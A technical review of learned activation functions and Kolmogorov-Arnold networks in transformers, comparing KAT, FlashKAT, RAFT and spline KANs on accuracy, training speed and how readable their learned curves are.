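Most of the evidence that learned functions can work in larger transformers comes from KAT. Yang and Wang trained it on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. DeiT is an ordinary vision transformer with a better training procedure, and it is the fairest baseline because KAT mostly follows that procedure. Raffel and Chen later retrained KAT with faster code, which gives some idea of how much the results vary between runs.

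| Parameters | DeiT accuracy (%) | KAT accuracy (%) | KAT, retrained by Raffel and Chen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 72.2 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| 22.1 million | 79.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| 86.6 million | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

The models in each row have the same number of parameters and nearly the same FLOPs. KAT uses about 5% more FLOPs at the smallest size and 1% more at the largest.

KAT beats DeiT by 2.4 points at the smallest size, 1.4 at the middle size and 0.5 at the largest. Yang and Wang's text gives the middle margin as 2.4 points, but their table doesn't support this. The 2.4-point gap is between KAT and ViT-S, an ordinary vision transformer that scored 78.8%. Their headline improvement of about three points for the largest model is also measured against ViT, which is a weaker baseline than DeiT.

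KAT's lead over DeiT shrinks with size even when measured as the share of DeiT's errors it removes, which allows for high scores being harder to improve. That share is about 9% at the smallest size, 7% at the middle size and 3% at the largest. The lead also shrank when Yang and Wang used KAT as part of larger systems. For finding objects in pictures, its advantage over a standard transformer fell from 3.0 points in a system with 45 million parameters to 1.4 in one with 114 million. For labelling every pixel, it fell from 2.6 points at 57 million parameters to 0.2 at 142 million. Three sizes are too few to predict how a much larger KAT would perform, but these results give no reason to expect its advantage to grow.

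Yang and Wang also report 82.8% for a large KAT that started from a trained ViT. That model had the ViT's training as well as its own, so a fair comparison would need a ViT with the same extra training.

Vision transformers with plain KAN layers did far worse. The tiny version reached 64.9% and the small version 62.9%, although each had more than twice the parameters of the matching DeiT. Performance got worse as the model grew, and training failed altogether at 199.8 million parameters.

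### How much of KAT's lead comes from the curves?

KAT differs from DeiT in more than its activation functions. Yang and Wang start its attention layers with Mimetic Initialization, a method that chooses starting weights resembling those of trained attention layers. They don't mention using it for the ViT and DeiT baselines. The method might explain some of KAT's lead, but Raffel and Chen also use it, so their runs can't show whether it does. Neither paper includes the obvious control, a DeiT with the same attention initialization.

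The most useful evidence comes from a test with the 5.7-million-parameter model. Yang and Wang kept the ordinary MLP and changed only its activation function:

| Activation function | Learned? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | no | 69.8 |
| GELU | no | 72.7 |
| ReLU | no | 72.8 |
| PReLU (ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs) | yes | 73.2 |
| Rational, without groups | yes | 73.6 |
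| Full KAT | yes | 74.6 |

Replacing GELU with a rational function added 0.9 points. The remaining point came from some mix of KAT's other changes, including the groups, the extra functions before the first weight matrix, the new starting weights and possibly the attention initialisation. The individual figures need some caution, though, because the gap of almost three points between SiLU and GELU is surprising. The two functions have similar shapes, and the full model does well even though half of its curves start as SiLU.

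KAT's performance depended heavily on the starting shape of its learned curves. When Yang and Wang started all of them as the identity, the tiny model reached only 69.7%, three points below an ordinary MLP with fixed GELU. This happened even though the curves were rational functions, which training could have bent into a good approximation of GELU. Starting the second set of curves as GELU or SiLU gave 74.5% and 74.6%. Learning a good activation function therefore depends partly on the designer already knowing roughly what one looks like.

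### Why KAT trained so slowly

Raffel and Chen compared training speeds on an H200, a recent data-centre GPU, and found that KAT took 102 times as long as a ViT for the smallest model, 123 times for the middle one and 116 times for the largest. Judging by its FLOP count, KAT should train almost as fast as a ViT. At the measured 88 images per second, even the smallest KAT would need about seven weeks to train on one H200.

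To find the cause, Raffel and Chen made the GPU repeat the arithmetic in the rational functions up to eight times. The running time didn't change, so arithmetic wasn't limiting the speed. They then timed the two halves of a training step separately. The forward pass, which computes the model's output, took about 5 milliseconds for one set of rational functions. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, took 1.03 seconds.

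The delay came from adding up the adjustments. In this test, the layer had 8 groups of 10 coefficients, or 80 coefficients. The input contained 1,024 images, each with 197 tokens of 768 channels, which makes about 155 million values. Each value contributes to the adjustment of ten coefficients. The original code added each contribution directly to a running total in the GPU's main memory with an atomic add, an operation that keeps two processes from changing the same total at once by making one wait for the other. About 1.5 billion additions therefore went to just 80 memory locations. For every cycle of useful work, a group of threads spent 412 cycles waiting for main memory.

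The coefficient sharing that keeps KAT's FLOP count low is partly responsible for the problem, because it sends many contributions to few coefficients. An ordinary activation function avoids the problem because it has no coefficients to adjust.

Raffel and Chen's version, FlashKAT, divides the work so that each block of threads handles a single group. The block adds up its contributions in fast local memory, then sends one total per coefficient to main memory. This cut the backward pass from 1.03 seconds to 7.3 milliseconds and made rounding errors in the adjustments about a hundred times smaller.

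| Parameters | ViT (images per second) | KAT | FlashKAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 8,955 | 88 | 6,318 |
| 22.1 million | 5,312 | 43 | 3,742 |
| 86.6 million | 2,457 | 21 | 1,802 |

Raffel and Chen describe the remaining speed gap as about 25%, but it is slightly larger in their own figures. FlashKAT processes 27% to 30% fewer images per second, so the same training takes 36% to 42% longer. Nobody has reported whether a DeiT with that much extra training time would catch up with KAT, though at the largest size it would have to gain only half a point.

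### Changing only the activation function

Tang and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, avoided the problem of KAT's attention initialisation by keeping everything fixed except the activation. They trained three kinds of vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller image collection:

| Model | GELU accuracy (%) | Rational accuracy (%) | Extra training time |
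|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 22 million parameters | 58.15 | 58.35 | 8% |
| Swin-T, 28 million | 60.76 | 60.66 | 6% |
| CaiT-S24, about 47 million in its standard form | 55.30 | 56.15 | 13% |

Only the CaiT result shows a noticeable improvement. The other two differences are small enough to be chance, especially since Tang and Townsend don't report how much these models' results varied across repeated runs. They ran their experiments on a single laptop and list the small scale as a limitation.

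Rational functions brought larger benefits outside transformers. In simple image networks without normalisation (the rescaling step that transformers apply before each block), they beat the best fixed activation by 1.8 points in one network and 2.7 in another, averaged over five runs. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to control a simulated body, a rational network with 78,000 parameters scored 92.5 on one running task, while a GELU network with 627,000 parameters scored 91.0. The advantage was not always this large, and at equal width the rational networks took about a third longer to train.

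Normalisation may explain why transformers gained less. When Tang and Townsend added a form of it to the simple image networks, the rational versions got worse, while the fixed ones mostly held steady or improved. In the larger network, GELU then reached 92.2% and the best rational version 92.1%. The researchers argue that the two interfere during training because normalisation learns to shift and stretch its output, and a rational function can already do the same to its input by changing its coefficients. Consistent with this, a ViT with rational functions and no normalisation reached 61.2%, about three points more than the version with normalisation. The GELU and ReLU versions failed to train without it. But removing normalisation harmed some other models, so it isn't a general solution.

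The paper also contains a mathematical argument for rational functions. To imitate GELU with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a rational network needs a size of order

$$\big(\log\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^3,$$

whereas some rational functions require a GELU network with bounded weights to have a size of at least order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the first expression grows far more slowly. At an error of one in a million, however, it equals about 18 and the second about 14, and both leave out unknown constants. The theorem therefore describes extreme precision and doesn't predict an advantage in an ordinary trained network. Tang and Townsend themselves noticed that their learned functions mostly received inputs where the curves were smooth and changed slowly, and so made little use of the sharp features that rational functions represent so well.

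For text, the closest equivalent is RAFT, the version of BERT with one rational function per layer and roughly 110 million parameters. Fang and colleagues compared it with the same model using GELU. They measured perplexity, where a score of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. RAFT's perplexity was slightly lower (better), at 5.00 compared with 5.18 for the GELU model. But RAFT took 16 hours to train and the GELU model took 12, and with four more hours the GELU model might have done as well.

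### Language models with 14 million parameters

Alves and Vicente made the most careful comparison for models that generate text. They trained small transformers on the BabyLM corpus, about ten million words, largely child-directed and transcribed speech. The four main designs had 13.8 million parameters each, and they trained each design ten times with different random seeds.

The baselines were an ordinary GELU MLP and SwiGLU, an FFN that computes two sets of weighted sums, passes one through Swish, and multiplies the two together. Many recent language models use SwiGLU because it usually works better than GELU, so beating GELU alone would not be enough. The learned designs were GR-KAN and its polynomial counterpart, which uses Chebyshev polynomials.

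The researchers measured validation loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text. They also used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 59,875 pairs, and a supplement to it with 5,218 pairs. Guessing would score 50% on either.

| FFN | Validation loss (lower is better) | BLiMP (%) | BLiMP supplement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLP | 3.770 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
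| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.8 | 54.0 |
| GR-KAN | 3.800 | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| GELU MLP | 3.820 | 62.4 | 54.4 |

The differences in loss are small but very consistent across seeds. Both learned designs have lower loss than GELU, and SwiGLU's is lower still. On BLiMP, GR-KAN leads GELU by 0.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But SwiGLU, which has no learned curves, scores almost the same as GR-KAN, and the GELU model scores highest on the supplement. Every model performed at chance on a third test, of basic world knowledge, so it doesn't distinguish them.

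Alves and Vicente conclude that none of the four designs has a consistent advantage. They don't claim to have proved the designs equal, which would have required deciding in advance how small a difference to ignore. Even a tie is fairly good news for someone who wants to read the curves, since it means a small model can have shared learned functions without a measurable loss of grammatical ability.

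The designs with a curve on every connection did worse than the four main designs. Alves and Vicente tested a spline KAN and MLPEdge, which replaces each spline with a tiny MLP, using three to five seeds each. Both scored about 59% on a shorter version of BLiMP, compared with about 63% for the main designs, and their validation loss was about 0.25 higher. These FFNs also lack a hidden layer, which may explain some or all of the drop, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the curves.

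An earlier set of runs shows how much the ranking depends on the text. The models had 9 to 12 million parameters and were trained on GuppyLM, a collection of 60,000 short conversations with a fish character. GELU and Chebyshev tied at a loss of 0.277, GR-KAN had 0.278, and SwiGLU did marginally better than all three. The spline KAN had a significantly higher loss of 0.288, though it also had fewer parameters than the MLPs. MLPEdge had 0.286 even when Alves and Vicente matched its parameter count to the GELU model's.

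### Equal arithmetic, unequal time

The shared-curve designs in these small models use the same two weight matrices as an MLP, so their FLOP counts are within about 1% of the MLP's, but they run much more slowly. On an RTX A6000 GPU, one forward pass took 0.60 milliseconds for an MLP block, 2.72 for a GR-KAN block and 3.32 for a Chebyshev block.

On an Apple M4 Pro, Alves and Vicente measured 20.1 milliseconds for the Chebyshev block and 2.1 for the MLP. The Chebyshev block's two matrix multiplications took only 2.0 milliseconds. The learned curves took nearly all the rest, though they account for less than 1% of the arithmetic. An automatic tool for speeding up the code halved the block's time but left it more than four times slower than the MLP.

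These timings cover single blocks, but a complete model also spends time on attention and other operations. Generating the same amount of text with the GuppyLM models took 309 milliseconds for GELU, 381 for GR-KAN, 550 for Chebyshev and 613 for the spline KAN. The spline KAN was the slowest even though, by Alves and Vicente's count, its FFNs do less arithmetic than the MLP's. FlashKAT suggests specialised code could recover much of the lost time for rational functions, but for now these designs run slower than their FLOP counts would suggest.

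### Language models with 125 and 286 million parameters

Alves and Vicente ran two larger tests with different designs. In the first, they built a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, with MLPEdge in place of its FFNs, and trained it on Wikitext-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. It had 125 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 20.96, worse than the 16.58 reached by the MLP version with 124 million. It also took longer to train, 14.9 hours instead of 13.3.

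This is a large difference, equal to about 0.23 in loss, which is close to the gap between MLPEdge and the better designs on BabyLM. The two tests use different text and different tokens, so the match is rough, but it suggests that MLPEdge was already behind at the smaller size rather than failing only at the larger one. The result covers one design without a hidden layer, and Alves and Vicente didn't train a spline KAN at this size.

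The other test compared GR-KAN with SwiGLU at about 286 million parameters on the ClimbMix text dataset. It measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, and CORE, a combined score from standard benchmarks.

| FFN | Bits per byte (lower is better) | CORE score (higher is better) | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLP | 0.8464 | 0.154 | about 508,000 |
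| GR-KAN, 4 groups | 0.8904 | 0.128 | about 290,000 |
| GR-KAN, 8 groups | 0.9030 | 0.116 | about 290,000 |

GR-KAN was worse on both measures after the same number of training steps. It also processed text 43% more slowly, so at equal running time it would have been further behind. The version with more curves did worse than the version with fewer.

Part of the gap may come from the training procedure. Alves and Vicente trained the four-group model further, with lower learning rates and a limit on the size of each adjustment, and it improved to 0.8616 after 5,040 steps. It still didn't match the SwiGLU model, which reached 0.8464 in half as many steps. Because they changed the settings and didn't train the SwiGLU model further, this only shows that GR-KAN had not reached its limit.

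Errors in the code can also distort such comparisons. An earlier version of the software took the absolute value of each term in the rational function's denominator instead of the absolute value of their sum, which produces a different and more restricted set of curves. Alves and Vicente discarded all the GR-KAN results from that version, and the figures above come from the corrected one.

Each configuration at 125 and 286 million parameters was run only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with another random seed. The ClimbMix comparison was also short. It ran for 2,520 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, fewer than five per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is around twenty. Alves and Vicente say that a convincing claim about larger models would need at least 10,000 steps at 286 million parameters, several seeds, and intermediate models of 50 to 150 million parameters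 to show whether the gap grows or shrinks.

The largest model in the study, a GR-KAN with 286 million parameters, has only a few shared functions in each layer. The spline KANs have hundreds of thousands of separate curves to read, but even the one with the finest grid has only about 26 million parameters.

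## Can every learned function in a small language model be read?

A computer can plot and measure every learned function in a language model with 10 million parameters. Alves and Vicente did this for all 884,736 edge functions in their spline KAN and found that most are smooth, gently bent curves. But much of that simplicity comes from the coarse grid they chose, and it largely disappears in models with finer grids. They examined only the shapes of the curves, so their results don't show what any of the functions does with the text.

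### A model that talks like a fish

The model is the small one described earlier, with a single KAN layer of width 384 in each of its six FFNs and six trained numbers per curve.

Alves and Vicente trained the model on GuppyLM, a set of conversations with a fish. According to arman-bd's *GuppyLM*, the fish speaks in short, lowercase sentences about water, food and light, and knows nothing of money or politics. Asked about the meaning of life, it answers "food." A program wrote the 60,000 conversations by filling in about 60 templates with interchangeable parts, such as 17 types of food. The conversations cover 60 topics but contain only about 16,000 different replies, so many of the 3,000 test conversations probably end in a reply that also appears in the training data.

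The text is therefore very predictable. The spline KAN's validation loss of 0.288 is equivalent to choosing among an average of 1.33 equally likely tokens. A method that uses only the previous token has a loss of 3.55, equivalent to choosing among about 35. So the model has learned a lot about its corpus, but the corpus is far easier to predict than ordinary text.

In *KAN for Language Models*, a talk based on an earlier draft of the study, Alves says that the model is small enough to examine every edge but that a full study at the width of GPT-2 would be infeasible. That seems too pessimistic. Sampling this model's 884,736 curves at 200 points each produces 177 million numbers. The same kind of FFN at the dimensions of the small GPT-2 would have 7.1 million curves and produce 1.4 billion numbers, which is still little work for a GPU. Deciding what to do with the curves afterwards is harder.

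### Reconstructing and measuring a curve

To plot an edge function, Alves and Vicente take its six numbers from the trained model and put them into the formula, a weighted sum of SiLU and five spline bumps. They evaluate it at 200 points across the range of the input channel's grid. This gives the function the model uses rather than an approximation, which is an advantage over methods that have to estimate what part of a network does from its behaviour.

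The plotted range is less certain to match the one the finished model uses. Alves's talk describes a single grid adjustment, at step 500 of 8,000, which fits the grid points to the values passing through the model at that moment, and those values may have shifted later in training. The method also works without text, so it gives parts of a curve that the model rarely reaches the same weight as parts it uses all the time.

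The first measure, activity, is the typical height of the curve:

$$\text{activity} = \frac{\lVert\phi\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\lVert\phi\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared heights and $n$ is the number of points. Alves and Vicente call an edge inactive if its activity is 0.01 or less. Activity measures height and not variation, so a flat line at height 1 has an activity of 1 even though its output doesn't depend on its input.

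The nonlinearity score (NLS) measures how far the curve is from a straight line:

$$\mathrm{NLS} = \frac{\lVert\phi - \phi_{\text{lin}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi\rVert_2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{lin}}$ is the best-fitting straight line, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A straight line scores 0, and the parabola $x^2$ between −1 and 1 scores 0.67. Alves and Vicente count an edge as nonlinear if it scores above 0.1.

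Functional principal component analysis compares the curves with one another. It looks for a few standard shapes $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that, in different amounts, reproduce all the curves in a layer:

$$\phi_{ji}(x) \approx \text{mean}(x) + a_1p_1(x) + a_2p_2(x) + a_3p_3(x) + a_4p_4(x).$$

All edges in the layer share the same standard shapes, but each edge has its own amounts $a_1$ to $a_4$. If four shapes account for nearly all the variance between the curves, a reader can describe any edge in the layer with four numbers.

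The last measure is the closest to what Alice did in the toy problem. For each of the 50 most active edges in each layer, Alves and Vicente fit six candidate formulas and keep the best. A fit counts as a success if $R^2$, the share of the curve's variance that the formula reproduces, is at least 0.99. At that threshold, the formula's typical error is about a tenth of the curve's standard deviation, so the test is strict but doesn't require an exact match.

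### Mostly gentle bends

By these measures, 87.8% of the edges are nonlinear and 0.4% are inactive. Four standard shapes account for 99.9% of the variance in each layer. Of the 300 edges that Alves and Vicente tested against the six formulas, 280 (93.3%) passed.

Although most edges are classed as nonlinear, a typical edge is a line with a gentle bend. The median nonlinearity score is 0.281, and at that level a straight line accounts for about 92% of the curve's squared height. The share of edges classed as nonlinear also depends on the cut-off. In a repeat with three random seeds, it was 97% with a cut-off of 0.05, 88% with 0.1 and 67% with 0.2.

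The low share of inactive edges makes the model harder to read. In the toy problem, the sparsity penalty and pruning removed twelve of the fifteen curves, so Alice had only three to read. In this model, only about 3,500 of the 884,736 curves are close to zero everywhere, although the study's pruning experiment shows that many more can be removed with little damage.

The overall statistics hardly change between training runs, but a particular edge may still change shape. Across the three seeds, the nonlinear share stayed between 88.25% and 88.43%. *The Wrath of KAN* (2025), which uses a small KAN to imitate a radio signal from the early universe, reports that the learned curves could change from one training run to the next and warns that this may prevent anyone from linking them directly to physical equations. Someone who carefully described one edge of the fish model might have to start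 again after retraining it, even if the percentages stayed the same.

### How much of this comes from training?

Alves and Vicente made the same measurements on untrained networks. They also repeated the audit on a model trained on BabyLM, the corpus from their main comparison of designs. This model has the same 884,736 edges, but its larger vocabulary brings it to about 12 million parameters.

| Measure | Trained on GuppyLM | Trained on BabyLM (five seeds) | Untrained |
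|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity score | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear edges | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive edges | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variance in four standard shapes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tested edges that fit a formula | 93.3% | 92.8% | 63–64% |

The two trained models have closely matching curves, although one was trained on templates about a fish tank and the other on varied English. So the fish's narrow vocabulary doesn't explain why the curves are gentle.

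The last column is more of a problem because the untrained network matches the trained ones on every measure except the formula fits. Alves and Vicente therefore no longer treat the four standard shapes as evidence of learning. Their figures support the same conclusion about the nonlinear edges, which make up a slightly larger share of the untrained network than of the trained ones.

The nonlinear share is high because every edge function includes a SiLU term, which is itself curved. SiLU scores about 0.23 on the nonlinearity measure between −1 and 1, and about 0.34 between −2 and 2, so an edge counts as nonlinear even if its spline contributes nothing.

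One way to test whether the learned part of a curve matters is to remove the spline and keep the SiLU term. Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, did this on a forecasting KAN with two hidden layers of 64 nodes. The forecasts got worse, which shows that the splines contributed to them in that network. On weather data, removing the splines did up to 41% as much harm as deleting the edges completely. The same test on the fish model would show how many of its edges are more than scaled copies of SiLU.

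### Why four shapes are enough

The 99.9% figure follows almost entirely from the way Alves and Vicente built the curves. Each edge function is a weighted sum of the same six functions, five bumps and SiLU, so six standard shapes would reproduce every curve in a layer perfectly, even if the weights were random.

Four numbers account for almost all the visible variety in the learned functions because some of the six ingredients are nearly redundant. A cubic spline on two intervals consists of two cubic pieces joined in the middle. If both pieces were the same cubic, four numbers would describe the curve: its height, slope, bend and S-shape. The joint adds a fifth number, which lets the S-shape change halfway along. This barely changes the plot because the two pieces must still meet with the same height, slope and curvature. The sixth ingredient, SiLU, is so smooth over a short range that a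 cubic can approximate it well.

Alves and Vicente confirmed this by varying the size of the random starting coefficients over two orders of magnitude, and the figure stayed at 99.9%. An earlier draft gave 82.3% for the untrained network, which would have suggested that training made the curves more alike. They withdrew that figure because they couldn't reproduce it with a two-interval grid, and because five bumps can't produce the oscillating curves the draft described.

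The same constraint partly explains the formula fits. Curves this simple are easy to match, so about 190 of the 300 tested edges pass before training. Training raises the number to about 280. This increase appears on both corpora and is the audit's best evidence that training itself makes curves more readable.

### Finer grids

If the coarse grid limits the curves to simple shapes, a finer grid should show what the model learns with more freedom. Alves and Vicente trained the same six-layer model with grids of 2, 5, 10 and 20 intervals, using more training steps for finer grids. The model sizes in the table are calculated from the number of coefficients per curve.

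| Grid intervals | Numbers per curve | Parameters | Validation loss | Variance in four shapes, trained | Variance in four shapes, untrained | Tested edges that fit a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9.8 million | 0.288 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 9 | 12.5 million | 0.312 | 91% | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 14 | 16.9 million | 0.371 | 75% | 65% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24 | 25.8 million | 3.02 | 62% | not given | 1% |

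Out of 300 tested edges, the number that fit a formula falls from 291 to 56, then 40, then 3 as the grid gets finer. (The first row differs from the 93.3% above because the paper gives a range of 93% to 97% for trained models with the coarsest grid.) A grid of five intervals is the default in the software that Alves describes, so someone who trained this model without changing that setting would have found that four in five of the strongest curves matched none of the formulas.

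The losses at the first three grid sizes run from 0.288 to 0.371. Alves and Vicente call them comparable and conclude that the extra flexibility, not poor training, made the curves harder to describe. But elsewhere in the study they treat a difference of 0.011 between the spline KAN and an ordinary MLP as clearly significant, and the spread here is more than seven times as large. All three models still do far better than the simple previous-token method, which has a loss of 3.55, so they have clearly learned the task. The model with 20 intervals has not, so its 1% result is little guide to what a successful fine-grid KAN would look like.

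It is also unclear whether the rough curves do anything useful. Fine-grid curves start out rough because their many coefficients are random, and training adjusts each coefficient using only the values that land near its bump, so some of the roughness may be left over from the start. With ten intervals, four shapes cover 65% of the variance before training and 75% after, which fits this idea because training made the curves more alike but not simple. The loss also gets worse as the grid gets finer. A penalty on rough curves might therefore make them somewhat more readable without hurting the model's predictions.

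There is some evidence for this outside transformers. In *MetaCluster*, Raffel, Renjith and Chen (2025) trained a small two-layer KAN with five grid intervals on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The coefficients of its edge functions, mapped in two dimensions, formed a diffuse cloud with no clear structure, much as the fish model's results at five intervals would suggest. They then trained a version in which a small helper network generates every edge function from a short code, which forces the functions into one family. Accuracy fell only from 47.5% to 46.3%.

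Next, Raffel and colleagues replaced the curves in each layer with 16 shared ones. After a little more training, the restricted version still scored 46.0%, while the ordinary KAN fell to 43.7% with the same extra training. So the network hardly needed its variety of shapes, and a person could look at all 16 curves in a layer in a few minutes. They would still need the table that records which connection uses which curve, and most of what the network had learned would now be in that table. The experiments covered image classifiers and equation problems, so it is an open question whether 16 curves per layer would work in a language model.

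### What the 300 formula fits can show

The formula test covered 300 of the 884,736 edges, or about one in 2,900. Alves and Vicente chose the most active edges, which makes sense if those matter most, but it means the 93.3% figure can't be applied to the rest. Weaker curves could be simpler, if most are scaled-down copies of SiLU, or rougher, if training shaped them less. Testing a random sample of a few thousand edges would settle this with little effort. Anyone can run this test, because ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026), published by the University of São Paulo group behind the audit, includes the trained models at all four grid sizes.

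A successful fit also doesn't identify a unique formula. Between −1 and 1, a parabola fits a cosine with an $R^2$ of 0.9995, far above the threshold. In the physics problem described earlier, the known law could distinguish a parabola from a hyperbolic cosine, but an edge in a language model has no known law. Alves and Vicente present the fits as approximations over the plotted range, not as discoveries of underlying laws.

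A failed fit may matter very little. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) fits formulas to the edges of small KANs trained to solve equations. The edges with lower $R^2$ were nearly constant, so their small wiggles were hard to match but contributed little. Some failures in the fine-grid fish models could be of this kind, since a nearly flat curve can rank among the most active if its values are high enough.

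Formulas that fit each curve well may still describe the network poorly. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of fitting each trained curve separately, because it ignores the effect on the rest of the network. In one of its examples, a small KAN learned $\sin(x)/x$ accurately but spread the computation across its curves in a way that did not resemble a sine and a division. Liu and colleagues used a stronger test in the toy problem by putting the formulas into the network and measuring the error again. Doing the same for a whole layer of the fish model would show how much of its behaviour the formulas capture.

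### Probing an ordinary MLP

Alves and Vicente also drew curves for an ordinary MLP trained on the same corpus. An MLP has no edge functions, so they made substitutes. They set all the inputs to a block to zero except one, varied that one from −2 to 2, and recorded an output. For input $i$ and output $j$, Alves's talk gives the curve as

$$\phi^{\text{MLP}}_{ji}(x) = \sum_h W_{2,jh}\,\sigma(W_{1,hi}\,x + b_h),$$

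where $h$ runs over the hidden units.

The MLP's curves are almost as nonlinear as the KAN's, with a median score of 0.268 compared with 0.281. The medians barely vary by layer, from 0.266 to 0.271 in the MLP and from 0.279 to 0.282 in the KAN. The difference is highly significant in a statistical test, but Alves warns against relying on the test because edges in a layer share grids and are not independent observations. The plotting range might also explain the whole difference, since SiLU's score rises by half when the range doubles, and the KAN's curves cover whatever range their grids had. In a later check, the median was 0.282 in the first layer of the small MLP and 0.293 in the first layer of a GPT-2-sized MLP model with 124 million parameters.

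A high share of nonlinear curves is therefore not unique to KANs. The KAN differs from the MLP because its curves are exact parts of the model. For any input, the 384 edge functions that lead to an output add up to exactly the value the block computes. The MLP's curves hold only when all the other inputs are zero, which never happens in normal use.

A hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ responds to $x_1$ differently depending on $x_2$. When $x_2$ is 0, the curve for $x_1$ is flat up to 0 and then rises. When $x_2$ is 3, the bend moves to −3, so the curve is a straight line between −2 and 2. Each plot is correct for only one setting of the other input, and a real block has hundreds of other inputs. Someone who edited the MLP based on these curves could easily be misled, whereas a KAN edge follows its plotted curve in every context.

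### From shapes to meanings

The horizontal axis of each edge function is one of 384 coordinates of the rescaled residual stream. The audit doesn't identify what that coordinate represents at a given layer, or link any curve to a word, a topic or a habit of the fish. In the toy problem's terms, most of these edges have readable shapes, at least on the coarse grid, but no readable input or role. Mysore notes more generally that plotting a spline doesn't explain a prediction, because the plot doesn't show which inputs drive the edge or whether later layers use its output.

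Alves chose the fish corpus partly because its topics provide ready-made categories for this next step. One could record the values that reach an edge when the fish talks about food, repeat this for cats or bubbles, and check whether the values for each topic fall on different parts of the curve. The talk lists this as future work, along with identifying which edges produce fish-specific behaviour and which produce ordinary language.

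Only one other audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined KAN functions inside a language transformer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) replaced the FFNs of a small transformer with KAN layers whose edge functions are polynomials. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and it reached a validation loss of 2.89, nearly the same as a GPT-2 baseline with more parameters.

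They started with things the model represents, rather than with the curves. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then traced those features back to the polynomials that produce them, and in a case study identified polynomials involved in processing sentiment.

This gives some curves a role, which Alves and Vicente don't attempt in their audit. But the role comes from the SAE, and a researcher could also attach an SAE to an ordinary MLP. The benefit of the KAN would be that the trace ends in a few exact curves instead of many interacting weights. A single case study of sentiment, one of the easier properties to find in a language model, can't show how often a feature traces back to few enough curves for a person to read them all.

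## What do the shared functions of rational-activation transformers show?

RAFT and KAT learn only a few curves, which differ between layers, and RAFT's also change with the task. These curves reveal little about individual units, because dozens to thousands of units share each one. Even a curve's slope, width and position are hard to interpret, since changes in the surrounding weights can cancel them exactly. Some language models with billions of parameters now have learned activation functions, but only two numbers shape each curve.

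### RAFT before and after fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues plotted all twelve activation curves of RAFT, which has 110 million parameters. The curves started as close copies of GELU, but after pretraining on Wikipedia they differed from layer to layer, and none resembled GELU or another common activation function. Some rose over one part of their range and fell over another.

These plots come from a single pretrained model, so they can't show whether another random seed would produce the same shapes. Fang and colleagues also pretrained a version whose curves started as ReLU, and its perplexity was nearly as good (5.08 versus 5.00). Comparing the two sets of curves would show how much the final shapes depend on the starting ones.

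The researchers then fine-tuned RAFT, training it further on specific tasks, including answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The curve in the top layer changed most and differed most between tasks, while those in the bottom layers changed less. Earlier studies of BERT had found the same pattern by other methods. In many layers, the curves for different tasks kept similar shapes but had different slopes.

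For MNLI and for QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the top layer's curve became almost flat, with outputs close to zero. Fang and colleagues suggest that the top FFN contributes little on these two tasks, but they didn't remove it to check.

A separate experiment suggests that the model didn't need these changes of shape. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and varied which parameters could change, though they always trained the final classification layer.

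| What fine-tuning could change | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| All parameters, including the curves | 79.40 |
| All parameters except the curves | 79.28 |
| Only the curves (117 numbers) | 62.56 |
| Only 117 of the biases | 59.62 |

(The count of 117 includes one extra curve near the model's output.)

Freezing the curves made almost no difference to the average score. On MNLI, the model with frozen curves scored slightly higher, 81.1% compared with 80.9%, although its top curve could not flatten. Flattening the top curve is therefore one way for the network to adapt to MNLI, but changing only the weights works just as well.

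Fine-tuning only RAFT's activation functions did much worse than full fine-tuning, but about three points better than fine-tuning the same number of biases. So the activation functions can hold some information about a task, though far less than the weights.

### KAT's similar curves within each layer

Yang and Wang plotted the functions of the 22.1-million-parameter KAT. The eight functions within a layer followed similar trends, while functions in different layers tended to differ.

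The eight functions are similar partly because they share some coefficients and start from the same curve. The design also divides the channels into groups before training, so the groups don't correspond to different kinds of information at the start. The similarity might mean that one function per layer would be enough, but the shared coefficients would make the curves look alike even if it weren't.

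The differences between layers are better evidence of learning. Each layer has its own coefficients but starts from the same pair of curves, so training must have caused these differences.

### What a curve can show about a layer

Each function in this KAT acts on 48 channels or 192 hidden units, while each function in RAFT acts on all the hidden units in a layer. Two units in the same RAFT layer would have the same activation function even if one responded to negation and the other to place names.

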